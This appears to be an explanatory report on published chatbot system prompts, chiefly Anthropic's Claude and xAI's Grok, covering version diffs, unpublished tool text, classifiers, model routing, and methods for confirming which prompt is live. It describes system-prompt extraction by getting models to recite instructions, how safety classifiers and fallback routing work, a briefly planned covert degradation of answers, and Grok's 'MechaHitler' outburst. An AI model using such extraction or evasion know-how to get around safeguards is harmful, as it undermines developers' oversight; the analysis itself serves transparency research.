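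A second passage extends the ban to pictures, including those Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not draw a known character, even in a different pose or different colors. It must judge a request by what the finished picture would look like, so describing a character can count as naming it. The prompt gives the example of a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. If Claude offers an original drawing instead, it must not point out what would make the drawing look more like the known character.

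Suppose a songwriter pastes in her own unreleased verses in September and Claude won't repeat them. The published text contains a line that closely fits her case, and its date fits too. If the same thing had happened to her with Fable 5 in August, the dates would rule out the September line as the cause, and the prompt published at the time would offer no other explanation.

The published prompts cannot show that the new rule changed Claude's behavior. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, the date on its prompt, so the weights and the instructions changed on the same day. Either change, or both, could explain more refusals in September than in August.

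### Why a date is weak evidence of motive

Willison doubts that the timing of the lyrics rule is a coincidence. The rule appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training its models on databases of lyrics. His suspicion is reasonable, since a company being sued over lyrics would hardly want its chatbot to reproduce them for users.

But the date on the entry is a launch date, so it doesn't show when Anthropic decided on the rule. That may have been before the suit, or long before the news of it. The suit, as Willison describes it, is also about training. A rule about what Claude writes wouldn't undo that training, though it might keep Claude from producing embarrassing evidence.

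There are other possible reasons for the changes. Willison suggests one for the drawing rule that is unrelated to the courts, which is that Fable may have become so good at drawing with code that copied characters are a problem. Breunig, who compared the two prompts using an extracted copy of the newer one, reads such changes as adjustments to a new model's quirks and to the product's design. The rule on lyrics may also not have been new. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* breaks down an unofficial copy of the fuller Fable 5 prompt, which reportedly barred lyrics already. That copy is a weak source because people obtained it by getting the model to recite its instructions. If it is accurate, Anthropic only moved the rule from an unpublished part of the prompt to the published part, and the change looks like a response to a lawsuit partly because outsiders couldn't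 see the rule in the published text before.

The later prompts also make the lawsuit theory less convincing. Anthropic revised the prompt for Opus 5 on October 30 and again on November 9, and neither published text bans lyrics. If fear of a lawsuit had driven the change, one would expect the company to protect its other models within two months. It may have done so in unpublished versions or through training, so this doesn't refute Willison. The pages give wording and dates but not reasons. To learn the reasons, an outsider needs something like Askell's 2024 explanation or the company's internal records.

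### How the pages become comparable versions

Prompts several thousand words long are hard to compare by eye. Programmers compare files with a "diff", which shows what was added or removed between two versions. Anthropic's pages don't provide one, so Willison built a tool that does. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* describes the first version, which he made in April 2026. He rebuilt the tool in September.

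Willison's software downloads the prompts as plain text, which Anthropic's documentation site returns when ".md" is added to a page's address. It splits the prompts into files and creates a history for each one in Git, the version-tracking system that GitHub uses. Some files cover a model family, so the history of the Fable file shows what changed from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Others cover a single model, and their histories show edits made between releases, such as the two that Anthropic made to Opus 4's prompt. The software checks for new text once a day. A model from OpenAI summarizes each change, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions without being swayed by them.

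Willison reconstructed the histories and backdated their commits to match the dates on Anthropic's pages, so they can't independently confirm those dates. xAI's commits on GitHub look similar, but they recorded when xAI itself changed a file.

In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used the tool on a larger revision, comparing the prompts of February 5 and April 16, 2026. Anthropic had greatly expanded the child safety rules and added a section on disordered eating. It had also allowed Claude to decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question. Willison connects this change with a popular trick of forcing a yes or no answer and posting the screenshot.

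Deletions are just as informative, but a reader with only the newer text would miss them. The February prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny this, because its knowledge cutoff was too early and its training data included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic removed the sentence from the prompt for Opus 4.7, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026. The motive is fairly clear here, because the same update includes the later cutoff, which made the sentence unnecessary.

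The April update also dropped a rule against saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The rule later came back, and the dated entries show when:

| Published entry | Ban on reproducing lyrics | Ban on "genuinely" |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | No | No |
| Fable 5, June 9 | No | No |
| Opus 5, July 24 | No | Yes |
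| Fable 5.1, September 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5, October 30 | No | Yes |
| Opus 5, November 9 | No | Yes |

Anthropic used the word ban in February, dropped it in April, restored it for Opus 5 in July and added it to the Fable prompt with Fable 5.1 in September. A reader who compared only the two Fable prompts would think the ban began in September. The earlier dates are consistent with the ban targeting a verbal habit that comes and goes with each new model, and they make any explanation based on events in September look doubtful.

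An archive also lets readers search all the prompts at once. The Fable 5.1 prompt refers people who ask about illegal drugs to three outside harm-reduction websites. Willison used a script to search every other Claude prompt on record and found no earlier links to sites other than Anthropic's.

### Edits to a model already in use

Comparing revisions of a single model's prompt comes closer to isolating the prompt's effect, because the text changes while the model's name stays the same. Opus 5 has three dated entries. Between July 24 and October 30, Anthropic added a section on doses of over-the-counter medicine for children and told Claude to avoid mannered writing, including asides set off by dashes. If Opus 5's use of dashes fell sharply at the end of October, the new instruction would be a more plausible cause than anything in the Fable comparison, although Anthropic could have changed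 other components on the same day.

The next edit shows the risk of guessing at Anthropic's reasons. The October 30 text already had a short passage on voting questions, under which Claude should not infer a choice from a user's party or ideology. On November 9 Anthropic added much fuller guidance. Claude may now help someone decide by setting out each race around their priorities, and it may name a candidate who fits their views, but it may not name a party that fits them or fill out a ballot. The reason for the timing is unclear, because Americans had already voted in the midterm elections on November 3. Anthropic may have been responding to what happened during the campaign, or the text may have been in use before the date on the page. The update also added Fable 5.2 to the list of current models, so the date could be that of a general refresh.

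Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as already available to customers. Someone investigating a Fable 5.2 chat needs a prompt published for that model. Neither the previous Fable prompt nor the Opus prompt from the same month is a safe substitute, as the lyrics rule shows.

### Beside xAI's archive

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat apps. By then xAI had not updated its archive for five months. Anthropic's prompts are clearly more useful for studying current behavior, since its entries continue for a year after xAI's stop.

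xAI's archive was broader while it lasted, since it extended to the company's API. Anthropic publishes nothing comparable for its own API or for Claude Code.

Anthropic's clearest advantage is its statement about unpublished versions. Outsiders who tried to explain Grok's outburst of July 2025 had no warning on GitHub that the bot's published prompt might be incomplete. Anthropic now gives its readers such a warning, after more than two years without one.

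xAI's method gave better dates, because a GitHub commit is timed to the second and Anthropic gives only the day. That precision matters for an incident like the one in May 2025, when Grok misbehaved for a few hours. A web page can also change without leaving a trace, which may have happened with Haiku 4.5. Willison noted in November 2025, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, that Anthropic had added a line about rude users to that model's prompt on November 19. When he described the model's page in September 2026, he mentioned entries from October 15, 2025 and January 18, 2026, but none in between. He may just have left one out, but if Anthropic removed it, anyone relying on the page today would assign the wrong prompt to two months of conversations.

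## What do published prompts leave out?

Even a complete archive of Anthropic's core prompts would contain only a small part of what Claude reads before it answers. The prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June 2026 is about 22,000 characters long, and the November prompt for Opus 5 is about 27,000. Unconfirmed leaks of Claude's fuller prompts reportedly run to about 120,000 characters in one case and 200,000 in another. If those figures are right, the published Fable 5 prompt would be between 11 and 18 percent of the whole.

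Much of the rest concerns tools. In May 2025 Breunig went through an earlier leaked prompt, also unconfirmed, that was 16,739 words long. Nearly 80 percent of it was about tools, and the description of the Google Drive search tool alone took more than 1,700 words.

Some of the missing components, such as classifiers and routing, are software outside the model, so they would be missing even if a company published every word the model reads.

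### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

Anthropic's published prompts include neither the tool descriptions nor the code that runs when Claude calls a tool.

*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) uses a leaked copy to describe the tool sections that Anthropic left out of the published prompt. The web search instructions alone took up 6,471 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. They set the number of searches by the kind of question, with at least five tool calls for a request for a "deep dive". They also limited Claude to one quotation of under 15 words per reply. If Claude seemed oddly unwilling to quote a newspaper that summer, the most likely reason was this limit, which readers of the published prompt could not see.

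The same section banned song lyrics in any form, more than 15 months before a lyrics rule appeared in the published prompt for Fable 5.1. If the copy is accurate, it is further evidence that the rule is older than the music publishers' lawsuit, although the suit may have led Anthropic to extend the rule to chats without search.

Search instructions also change without any sign in the published text. Breunig compared leaked copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts and found that the older one set a scale for tool calls, from one for a single fact to between five and ten for deeper research. The newer one replaced the scale with an instruction to use as many calls as needed and no more. If Fable 5.1 researched questions less thoroughly than Fable 5, this edit would be an obvious possible cause, but comparing the two published prompts would not reveal it.

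A tool description can also be wrong about what the tool can do. Claude can build small web applications, called artifacts, inside a chat. The leaked instructions listed the software libraries that artifacts could use and ruled out all others. Willison knew this was wrong because he had run artifacts that used Pyodide, which runs Python code in a browser. Claude might therefore have told a user that a project was impossible when the app supported it. The user would probably have blamed the model's ignorance rather than the mistake in its instructions.

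The clearest case of a rule that seemed to disappear involves end_conversation, a tool that lets Claude permanently close a chat. The published Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to use it on abusive users after a single warning. The published Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool, but the rules Willison got from the model cover two uses. Claude can close a chat at the user's request, once the user confirms they understand that this is permanent. It can also close one as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning.

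A model's account of its own instructions needs checking, but if this one is right, the rule had moved to an unpublished block and become stricter. Someone comparing the published prompts would have concluded that Anthropic had withdrawn the tool. If Claude then closed a chat, it would have seemed to be acting without permission.

### Search results and their ranking

When a model calls a search tool, its answer depends on which pages come back. For instance, when Grok 4 gave its surname as "MechaHitler", it took the name from a meme it had found on the web, not from an instruction.

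The search engine's ranking determines which pages the model is likely to read first, and the chatbot's developer may not control that ranking. Willison noted that the leaked Claude 4 instructions didn't name the search engine, which he believed was still Brave. The tool description that Breunig reproduced also suggests Brave, since it contains the label "BraveSearchParams". If an outside company supplies the results, a change in its ranking could alter Claude's answers without Anthropic changing anything.

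If the angry forum post about Dana's library moved from the second page of search results to the top overnight, the same model with the same system prompt might give her a neutral answer on Monday and a sneering one on Tuesday. The ranking may have changed again by the time anyone investigates, so any links in the reply may be the best remaining evidence of what the model read.

### Memory and user settings

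Anthropic's published prompts mention features such as memory and user preferences so that Claude can tell people about them. They don't include the text those features add, which is partly private and differs for each person.

Claude's "styles" are a simple example. When a user chooses a style such as Concise or Formal, the app inserts instructions about tone and vocabulary. According to the leaked Claude 4 prompt, Claude should follow these instructions without mentioning them unless they are directly relevant. A user who chose Concise and forgot about it might be annoyed by curt answers months later.

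That person could easily blame the wrong text. The prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French page for that model, ends with an instruction to keep outputs "reasonably concise". That instruction would explain the complaint, but a forgotten style setting would explain it just as well. The person could quickly check by switching the style back to Normal and asking again, although one reply wouldn't be conclusive.

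Claude's memory has its own rules about what to keep. The leaked prompts that Breunig compared list financial details as sensitive information. The Fable 5 version has a short entry that includes income, debts and credit scores. The Fable 5.1 version adds invoices for the user's own work and the amount saved so far toward a goal, but Claude may store rent, loan payments, budgets and savings goals.

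Under the newer rules, Claude might remember that a user is saving for a house and what rent she pays, but not how much she has saved. To her, this would look like a faulty memory. The published Fable 5 prompt has no section on what to remember, so she couldn't learn from it why the amount of her savings was missing or that the rules had changed between models.

### Values that software puts into a template

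A published prompt template leaves out the values that fill its slots when the model receives the prompt. The only slot in the Fable 5 prompt is for the date and time. Anthropic tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the date in the slot.

A wrong value there could do a lot of harm. If the software supplied a date from February 2026, Claude would treat its knowledge as a few weeks old when it was many months out of date. It might confidently name a former minister as the current one and see little reason to suggest a web search. The published instruction would still look sensible to readers, because it doesn't show the date the software supplied.

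xAI's Grok files allow more variation. Their names end in ".j2", the usual ending for Jinja, a common language for writing templates. Besides turning whole passages on or off, a Jinja template has slots that accept text of any length, so a slot could hold a date or several paragraphs of instructions. Nothing in the template itself limits what the software puts there.

A company could therefore publish a template identical to its live one and still omit the sentence responsible for an incident, because that sentence was in a value inserted into the template. An engineer might leave the value out without meaning to deceive anyone, thinking of it as data even if it works as an instruction to the model. To find out what text Grok received in a particular conversation, an investigator needs the finished prompt, after the software has filled in every slot and selected which passages to include.

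### Persona prompts

A persona prompt gives a chatbot a character to play. In 2025, after the "MechaHitler" outburst, Grok's website exposed the prompts for several personas that xAI offers. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes prompts for Ani, a romantic anime companion, and for doctor and therapist characters. Another prompt instructs Grok to be a "crazy conspiracist" who spends time on the message board 4chan and sincerely believes its own wild theories.

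This text was on xAI's own site, so it is better evidence than a model's account of its instructions. The list of xAI's published prompts that the Future of Life Institute compiled that November doesn't include it or any other companion prompt.

A screenshot might show Grok insisting that a secret cabal runs the world. If the user had chosen the conspiracist persona, Grok was doing what xAI had written for that character. A reader who didn't know about the persona would check the chat assistant's prompt, find no such instruction, and perhaps conclude that the model had picked up conspiracy theories in training. xAI wrote the persona deliberately, so its responsibility is different from what it would be if the behavior had come from training.

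The conspiracist's prompt also tells Grok to keep the user engaged by asking follow-up questions. In July, xAI had partly blamed the X bot's behavior on a similar instruction to "keep it engaging". When one product has a harmful instruction, other products may have similar ones, and someone who read only the published files would miss them.

### Reminders added during a conversation

Anthropic can also add instructions after a chat has begun. According to the published Fable 5 prompt, Claude may receive a reminder when a classifier or another condition triggers one. The prompt lists six reminders, one each for images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations, and a general "system warning". It doesn't include their wording, and it gives a purpose only for the long-conversation reminder, which is meant to help Claude keep following its instructions as a chat gets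 longer.

The long-conversation reminder is attached to the end of the user's message. Suppose a novelist has spent two hours writing a crime story with Claude, and Claude's tone abruptly changes from playful to stiff. Nothing in her latest message or the published prompt would explain the change. A reminder would, but it wouldn't appear on her screen or in a transcript copied from it.

The placement could also confuse the model. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious with text that looks like an official notice, because users can write such text themselves. Claude might therefore distrust a real reminder, or answer the novelist as if she had written it.

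In the published text, Anthropic promises that reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions. If Anthropic keeps that promise, a reminder could plausibly explain why Claude became more cautious late in a chat, but is unlikely to explain why it became reckless.

### Classifiers

A classifier can block a reply that the model would otherwise have given. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers describe a system in which one classifier screened the user's message and another screened the model's answer. They trained both from a constitution, a written set of rules that in this case covered chemical weapons. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's app, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

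*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is more accurate and needs less computation. A quick check screens every exchange, using signals that the model already produces internally as it writes. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second check that takes more computation, rather than refusing them itself. The system reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing, so it can act partway through a reply. When the researchers ran it on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, or about one in 2,000.

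That is a small share, but for a service with many millions of users it adds up to many puzzling refusals. Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable 5 how a toxin affects the nerves and gets no answer. The published prompt has a line against giving information on harmful substances, so he would naturally blame that line. But a classifier may have blocked the request, in which case deleting the line would have made no difference.

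Developers can usually tell whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the API marks both kinds of refusal the same way but can add a category, such as "bio" or "cyber", when a classifier was responsible. The category is sometimes missing even then, so its absence doesn't prove that the model declined.

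The student's words may not have been the trigger. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a harmless question can set off a classifier because of a web page in the search results. The company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that its work on reducing needless blocks includes "a range of account trust signals". This suggests two people could send identical messages to the same model and get different results.

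Classifiers can also change while the published prompt stays the same. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related interventions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Users could expect fewer interruptions when they asked about lab results or symptoms. On September 1, the page for the Fable 5 prompt still had only its original entry from June 9. Anyone who compared the model's answers to health questions in July and late August might have found a marked improvement that the published prompt did not explain.

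### Routing between models

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the usual result in Anthropic's apps is a switch to another model. The app runs the same request on a version of Opus, shows the user a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Which Opus model answers depends on the topic, as Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 and its help pages explain:

| Model the user chose | Flagged topic | Model that answers |
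|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Biology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Building advanced language models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |

The passage about redirected Fable requests in the published Opus 5 prompt lists only Opus 5 as a destination. A reader who relied on it would mistakenly look up the Opus 5 prompt to explain an answer to a redirected cybersecurity request that Opus 4.8 had written.

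After a switch, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. If a question about malware triggers the switch, Opus will also answer a later question about holiday plans. A user who missed the notice might think Fable had suddenly become worse. Users can turn off automatic switching, and the app then pauses the conversation when a classifier blocks a request.

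Routing can also distort tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5, which only approved organizations can use, scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests of its ability to develop cyberattacks. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its classifiers pass the questions to Opus 4.8. Someone who saw only Fable 5's results would underestimate what its weights can do.

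Outside researchers could make the same mistake through the API, where developers have to set up the switch themselves. After one request in a conversation has gone to the fallback model, later requests can go straight to it without the marker that showed the original switch. Bricken and colleagues therefore tell developers to check the usage record for each reply, and warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong.

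Anthropic now tells app users about these switches, but it launched Fable 5 with an exception. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted at the time, described safeguards against using Claude to develop advanced language models. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Instead of switching to another model, Anthropic would make Fable's own answers less effective, possibly by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

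Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's reversal the day after the launch and its admission that "we made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, Anthropic had revised the system card to describe a visible switch to Opus.

The hidden version was short-lived and narrow, but it matters to anyone who relies on published prompts because Anthropic listed changing the prompt as one of its methods. For some requests, the production prompt could have differed from the published one by design, with no sign of this in the published one. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Users would have had great difficulty discovering it otherwise, since a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary poor one.

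### Why companies withhold these parts

Anthropic says on its prompt pages that other versions of the core prompt exist, but it doesn't explain there why it leaves out so much. Its other texts suggest some reasons.

The best-supported reason for leaving details out is to prevent abuse. When Claude declines a request for child-safety reasons, the published Fable 5 prompt tells it to state the principle but not the cues it noticed, because describing the boundary "teaches how to reframe around it". The same argument applies to a classifier's exact rules. Knowing where the limit is would help someone trying to obtain weapons information, but most other people would have little use for it.

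Security is a related concern. Anthropic already warns Claude about users who fake messages from the company, and publishing the exact wording of its reminders would make the fakes more convincing. Publishing detailed tool descriptions might also help someone trick Claude into misusing a connection to a user's email or files.

Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason for leaving out tool instructions, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic blocks attempts to make Opus 5 reveal its internal reasoning and classes them as "distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. It evidently wants to stop competitors from copying its work that way, and it may also want to protect its tool instructions, many of which record fixes for problems it has run into. For example, Breunig found an instruction in the 2025 prompt not to confuse colleagues who share a first name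 when searching a user's email, and a competitor could copy that instruction without first running into the problem.

Companies may also leave out instructions that would embarrass them. The leaked Claude 4 search instructions tell Claude never to apologize for copyright infringement or admit to it, even if a user accuses it. The stated reason, that Claude is not a lawyer, is sensible enough, but a company facing copyright suits is unlikely to be eager to publish that instruction.

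In September 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that a company that hides its system prompt and tool descriptions is hiding "the most useful documentation" of its service from its most sophisticated users. In April 2026, he called the missing tool descriptions "arguably an even more important piece of documentation" than the prompts that Anthropic publishes. The Claude 4 sections support his view, because they would have told users how to get a more thorough search and which libraries an artifact could use. An official copy would also have let users report the mistake about Pyodide.

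He is probably right about ordinary tools. An attacker gains little from learning that "deep dive" leads to five searches. The case for secrecy is much stronger for classifiers and some of the reminders, because the details would mainly help people trying to get around them. Even there, a company can publish what a component does and when it changed without revealing its rules, as Anthropic did with the biology update. Secrecy has also largely failed for the tool text, because copies circulate and anyone determined to misuse them can try them out. Journalists still have no confirmed text to quote.

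## Can outsiders confirm that the published text is in use?

Outsiders can often show that a chatbot is using a particular published passage, but they can't show that it has no other instructions. The weakest check is to ask the chatbot what its instructions are. The strongest is to read the text as it leaves the user's computer, which works for some programming assistants but not for chat apps. When Dana asked about her library, her phone probably sent little more than her question, and the company's servers added the system prompt afterward, where she couldn't see it.

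### Asking the model

Many arguments about chatbots rest on the chatbot's own recitation of its system prompt, because recitations are quick to obtain. A recitation may be accurate, since language models are good at repeating text from their context. But they are also good at writing plausible text when they have nothing to repeat, and a reader may not be able to tell whether a recitation was copied or invented.

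Repeating the request in separate sessions helps. In July 2025 Willison tried a few ways to extract the instructions behind study mode, a ChatGPT feature that guides students through a problem instead of doing their work for them. He got the same result each time and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. The reasoning is sound, because a model making up a page of instructions would be unlikely to produce the same page every time.

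A chatbot that recites its system prompt may be repeating something other than the live prompt. It might have memorized an older version in training or found a copy on the web, or the company might have given it a harmless version to show to anyone who asked. In each case the text would come out the same every time, so consistent recitations don't prove that it is the live prompt. The problem is worse for published prompts, because a chatbot with a search tool can look them up. A match with the company's page may only mean that the chatbot has read the page.

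The test is better when search is off and the text is newer than the model's training data. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, and the prompt on Anthropic's page is dated September 1. If the model recited the new lyrics rule with search off, the rule was most likely in its context, although Anthropic might have used a draft of the prompt late in training.

Grok 4 Heavy, a slower version of Grok 4 available only to people who paid $300 a month, shows how many explanations one odd reply can have. In July 2025 a user asked for its system prompt, and it replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes". That answer was weak evidence, because the user had supplied the explanation and the model only had to agree. Willison still reported the refusal as a deliberate measure.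 This was a reasonable reading at first, because Heavy sometimes began to give parts of its prompt before something cut it off.

He then added two updates. In the first, he said the app's display might be at fault. Grok's prompt apparently contains tags in angle brackets, like those in a web page's code, and the app seemed unable to show text that included them. Another user had posted a screenshot that did show a page of instructions. If the display was at fault, xAI wasn't hiding anything, because Heavy had been including its prompt in its replies and the app had failed to show it.

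The second update raised doubt about whether the text Heavy recited was its own prompt. Heavy might have searched the web, found the prompt for the regular Grok 4 and repeated it. The text would then have been a real xAI prompt for a different product, and comparing it with xAI's files would have made it look more trustworthy than it was. Willison concluded that it was "impossible to tell for sure" because of the lack of transparency about how Heavy produced its answers.

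A model's recitation of its instructions is more useful when something else supports it. In August 2025 a user named Tommy Hughes got GPT-5 to recite what looked like hidden instructions that OpenAI adds in its API. They included a setting called "oververbosity", set to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't reproduce the recitation, but when he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity setting without mentioning a number, it answered that the setting was about 3 out of 10. The match is modest evidence, because a random guess would be 3 about one time in ten, and a model that tends to describe itself as concise would probably guess 3 more often. Willison also found that similar text had leaked from ChatGPT earlier, which makes it more likely that OpenAI wrote the text, but also that it was in GPT-5's training data.

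### Looking for behavior that gives the text away

A stronger check is to look for a marker, meaning behavior that the published text would produce but that would be very unlikely without it. The prompt for Fable 5.1 contains an unusually good one. In one of its examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the scripted reply has Claude name Sonic, say it can't draw him, and offer "a grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead.

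Willison typed the parent's request into Claude. The reply matched the script almost word for word, including the axolotl and the confetti streaming behind it, except that the axolotl was "blazing" instead of "grinding" across the letters of the greeting. Claude then drew the picture, not very well, and offered to add the boy's name or age.

Many models would recognize Sonic and decline to draw him, so the refusal alone would be weak evidence. The axolotl makes the test convincing because nothing in the request suggests an amphibian on a skateboard, and the chance of a model independently choosing one with a comet's tail must be tiny.

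The strength of such evidence depends on two rates: how often the marker appears when the text is present, and how often it appears when the text is absent. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a marker appears in 90 percent of replies with the text and 2 percent without it. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

0.90 / 0.02 = 45

Seeing the marker once multiplies the odds that the text is present by 45. Even odds become 45 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent, and a skeptic's odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 1, or about 83 percent. Not seeing the marker multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.98, which reduces them to about a tenth of what they were.

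The rate without the text is harder to measure. A tester could send the same request through the API without the system prompt, say 150 times. If the marker never appeared, its true rate would probably be below 2 percent. This control would also test the main rival explanation for the hedgehog reply, that Anthropic trained the model on its own example. If the axolotl appeared without the prompt, the reply would be evidence about the weights rather than the prompt. The API may differ from the app in other ways, but it's hard to see how any of those differences would stop the model from producing an axolotl it had learned in training.

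Search should be off for this test too, because Willison's account of the axolotl is now on the web, where a later version of Claude could find it.

A memorable rule can be a poor marker. OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 include a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Suppose GPT-5.5 would mention a goblin in one conversation out of 200 without the rule and never with it. A conversation free of goblins would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.995, or about 1.005, which is almost no evidence that the rule is in use. Most rules in a system prompt are similarly poor markers, because they forbid things that are rare anyway or ask for qualities, such as brevity, that training also produces.

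The hedgehog test therefore confirms that one passage was in use in one chat, around the date the prompt was published. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the page, though Anthropic would have little reason to use that passage and replace the text around it. It is no evidence against additions. If Anthropic had added ten secret lines to the end of the prompt, the script would still have been there and the parent asking for a banner would still have gotten the axolotl, so the likelihood ratio between the published text alone and the published text with additions is 1.

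Markers could help testers work out what is in the versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. The published prompt applies only to some chats with search off, so a tester could send the banner request 20 times with search off and 20 times with it on. If the axolotl appeared in both sets and the tester confirmed that the model hadn't searched for the answer, the unpublished version would probably contain the same passage.

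### Statistical tests

A marker works only for someone who knows which passage to look for. Statistical tests are more general, since they check whether two sources of text behave differently at all. Researchers developed them mainly because many companies resell access to other firms' models and may secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic approach. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under suspicion, collects many completions from each, and lines them up to count the positions at which two completions have the same character. Let *a* be the average count for pairs from the trusted copy, *b* the average for pairs from the service, and *c* the average for mixed pairs. The test uses

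*a* + *b* − 2*c*

If both sources are the same, mixed pairs match as often as the others and the result is close to zero. If *a* and *b* were both 20 and *c* were 14, the result would be 12. To find out whether 12 is large, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two piles many times and count how often the result is at least that high.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They found that the output of 11 services differed from that of Meta's own weights. The test also works without public weights if the tester compares a service's current output with its earlier output.

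In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) included hidden system prompts among the changes they tried to detect. For each question, they take one reply from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model. They score every reply by how well the trusted copy predicts its words, then note where the service's reply ranks. If the provider is honest, the service's replies should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If they cluster in one part of it, the service differs from the trusted copy. The questions can look like ordinary ones, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize the test and evade it.

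The newest of these tests uses much simpler questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices works like a fingerprint. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models and report high detection rates when one model secretly replaced another, at a cost of less than five cents per audit.

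| Test | Sample | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a change | What the tester must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 completions from each source | 5 percent in simulations, 1 percent in the Llama audit | 77.4 percent at the median, for compressed or watermarked models | A trusted source running the same settings |
| Zhu and colleagues | One reply per question from the service, many from the trusted copy | 5 percent | Higher than the first test's on the same number of requests | The model's weights on the tester's own machine |
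| Miao and colleagues | 250 requests across five questions | About 5 percent | High when one model replaces another | A trusted source, or its stored answers |

All three tests are hard to apply to a consumer app. They require a trusted reference to compare the app with, which for Claude or Grok would have to be a copy of the app known to be running the published prompt, and no outsider has one. The nearest substitute is the API with the published prompt pasted in, but Wang and colleagues found that adding circulating prompts to API requests did little to close the accuracy gap between API and app. A test using that substitute would probably show a difference even if the company had published its prompt faithfully.

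The tests also assume that the tester controls the settings. A chat app may not let the user fix how much randomness the model uses or what else goes into the context. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the configuration could make their test show a difference when the model was the same. This is partly encouraging, because it means the choice of a color can depend on the prompt. But their test can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model, a search tool or any other change in the service. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by questions at the edge of their knowledge, likewise interprets a rejection as showing only that the service was inconsistent with the reference under the conditions tested.

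A result of "no difference" is also easy to overrate, because it covers only the questions the tester asked. A secret rule about elections, for example, might not change how a model answers a question about its favorite color.

The most promising way to test a consumer app is probably to compare it with itself over time. A tester could send the same questions every week and look for a change in the answers on a date when the company's page shows no change to the prompt. The test would need a strict threshold, because a daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would report about 18 changes a year in an app that never changed.

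### Why absence is harder to prove

A tester can find a known passage with a single reply. Showing that there are no other instructions is harder, because the tester doesn't know what to look for and has to rule out every line the company might have added.

Suppose a hidden line affects one question in 1,000. If a tester asks *n* random questions, the chance of missing it every time is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

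1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a line in the prompt affects one question in 1,000, an outsider who asks 100 questions has only about a 10 percent chance of asking one that it affects. The chance is 63 percent after 1,000 questions and reaches 95 percent after about 3,000, which would take more than six days at one question a minute for eight hours a day. The number of questions needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of questions affected, so a line that affects one question in 10,000 would require about 30,000.

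If 3,000 answers all look ordinary, any hidden line in the prompt probably affects fewer than one question in 1,000. That doesn't rule out a hidden line, which could still affect thousands of people if the chatbot answers many millions of questions a day.

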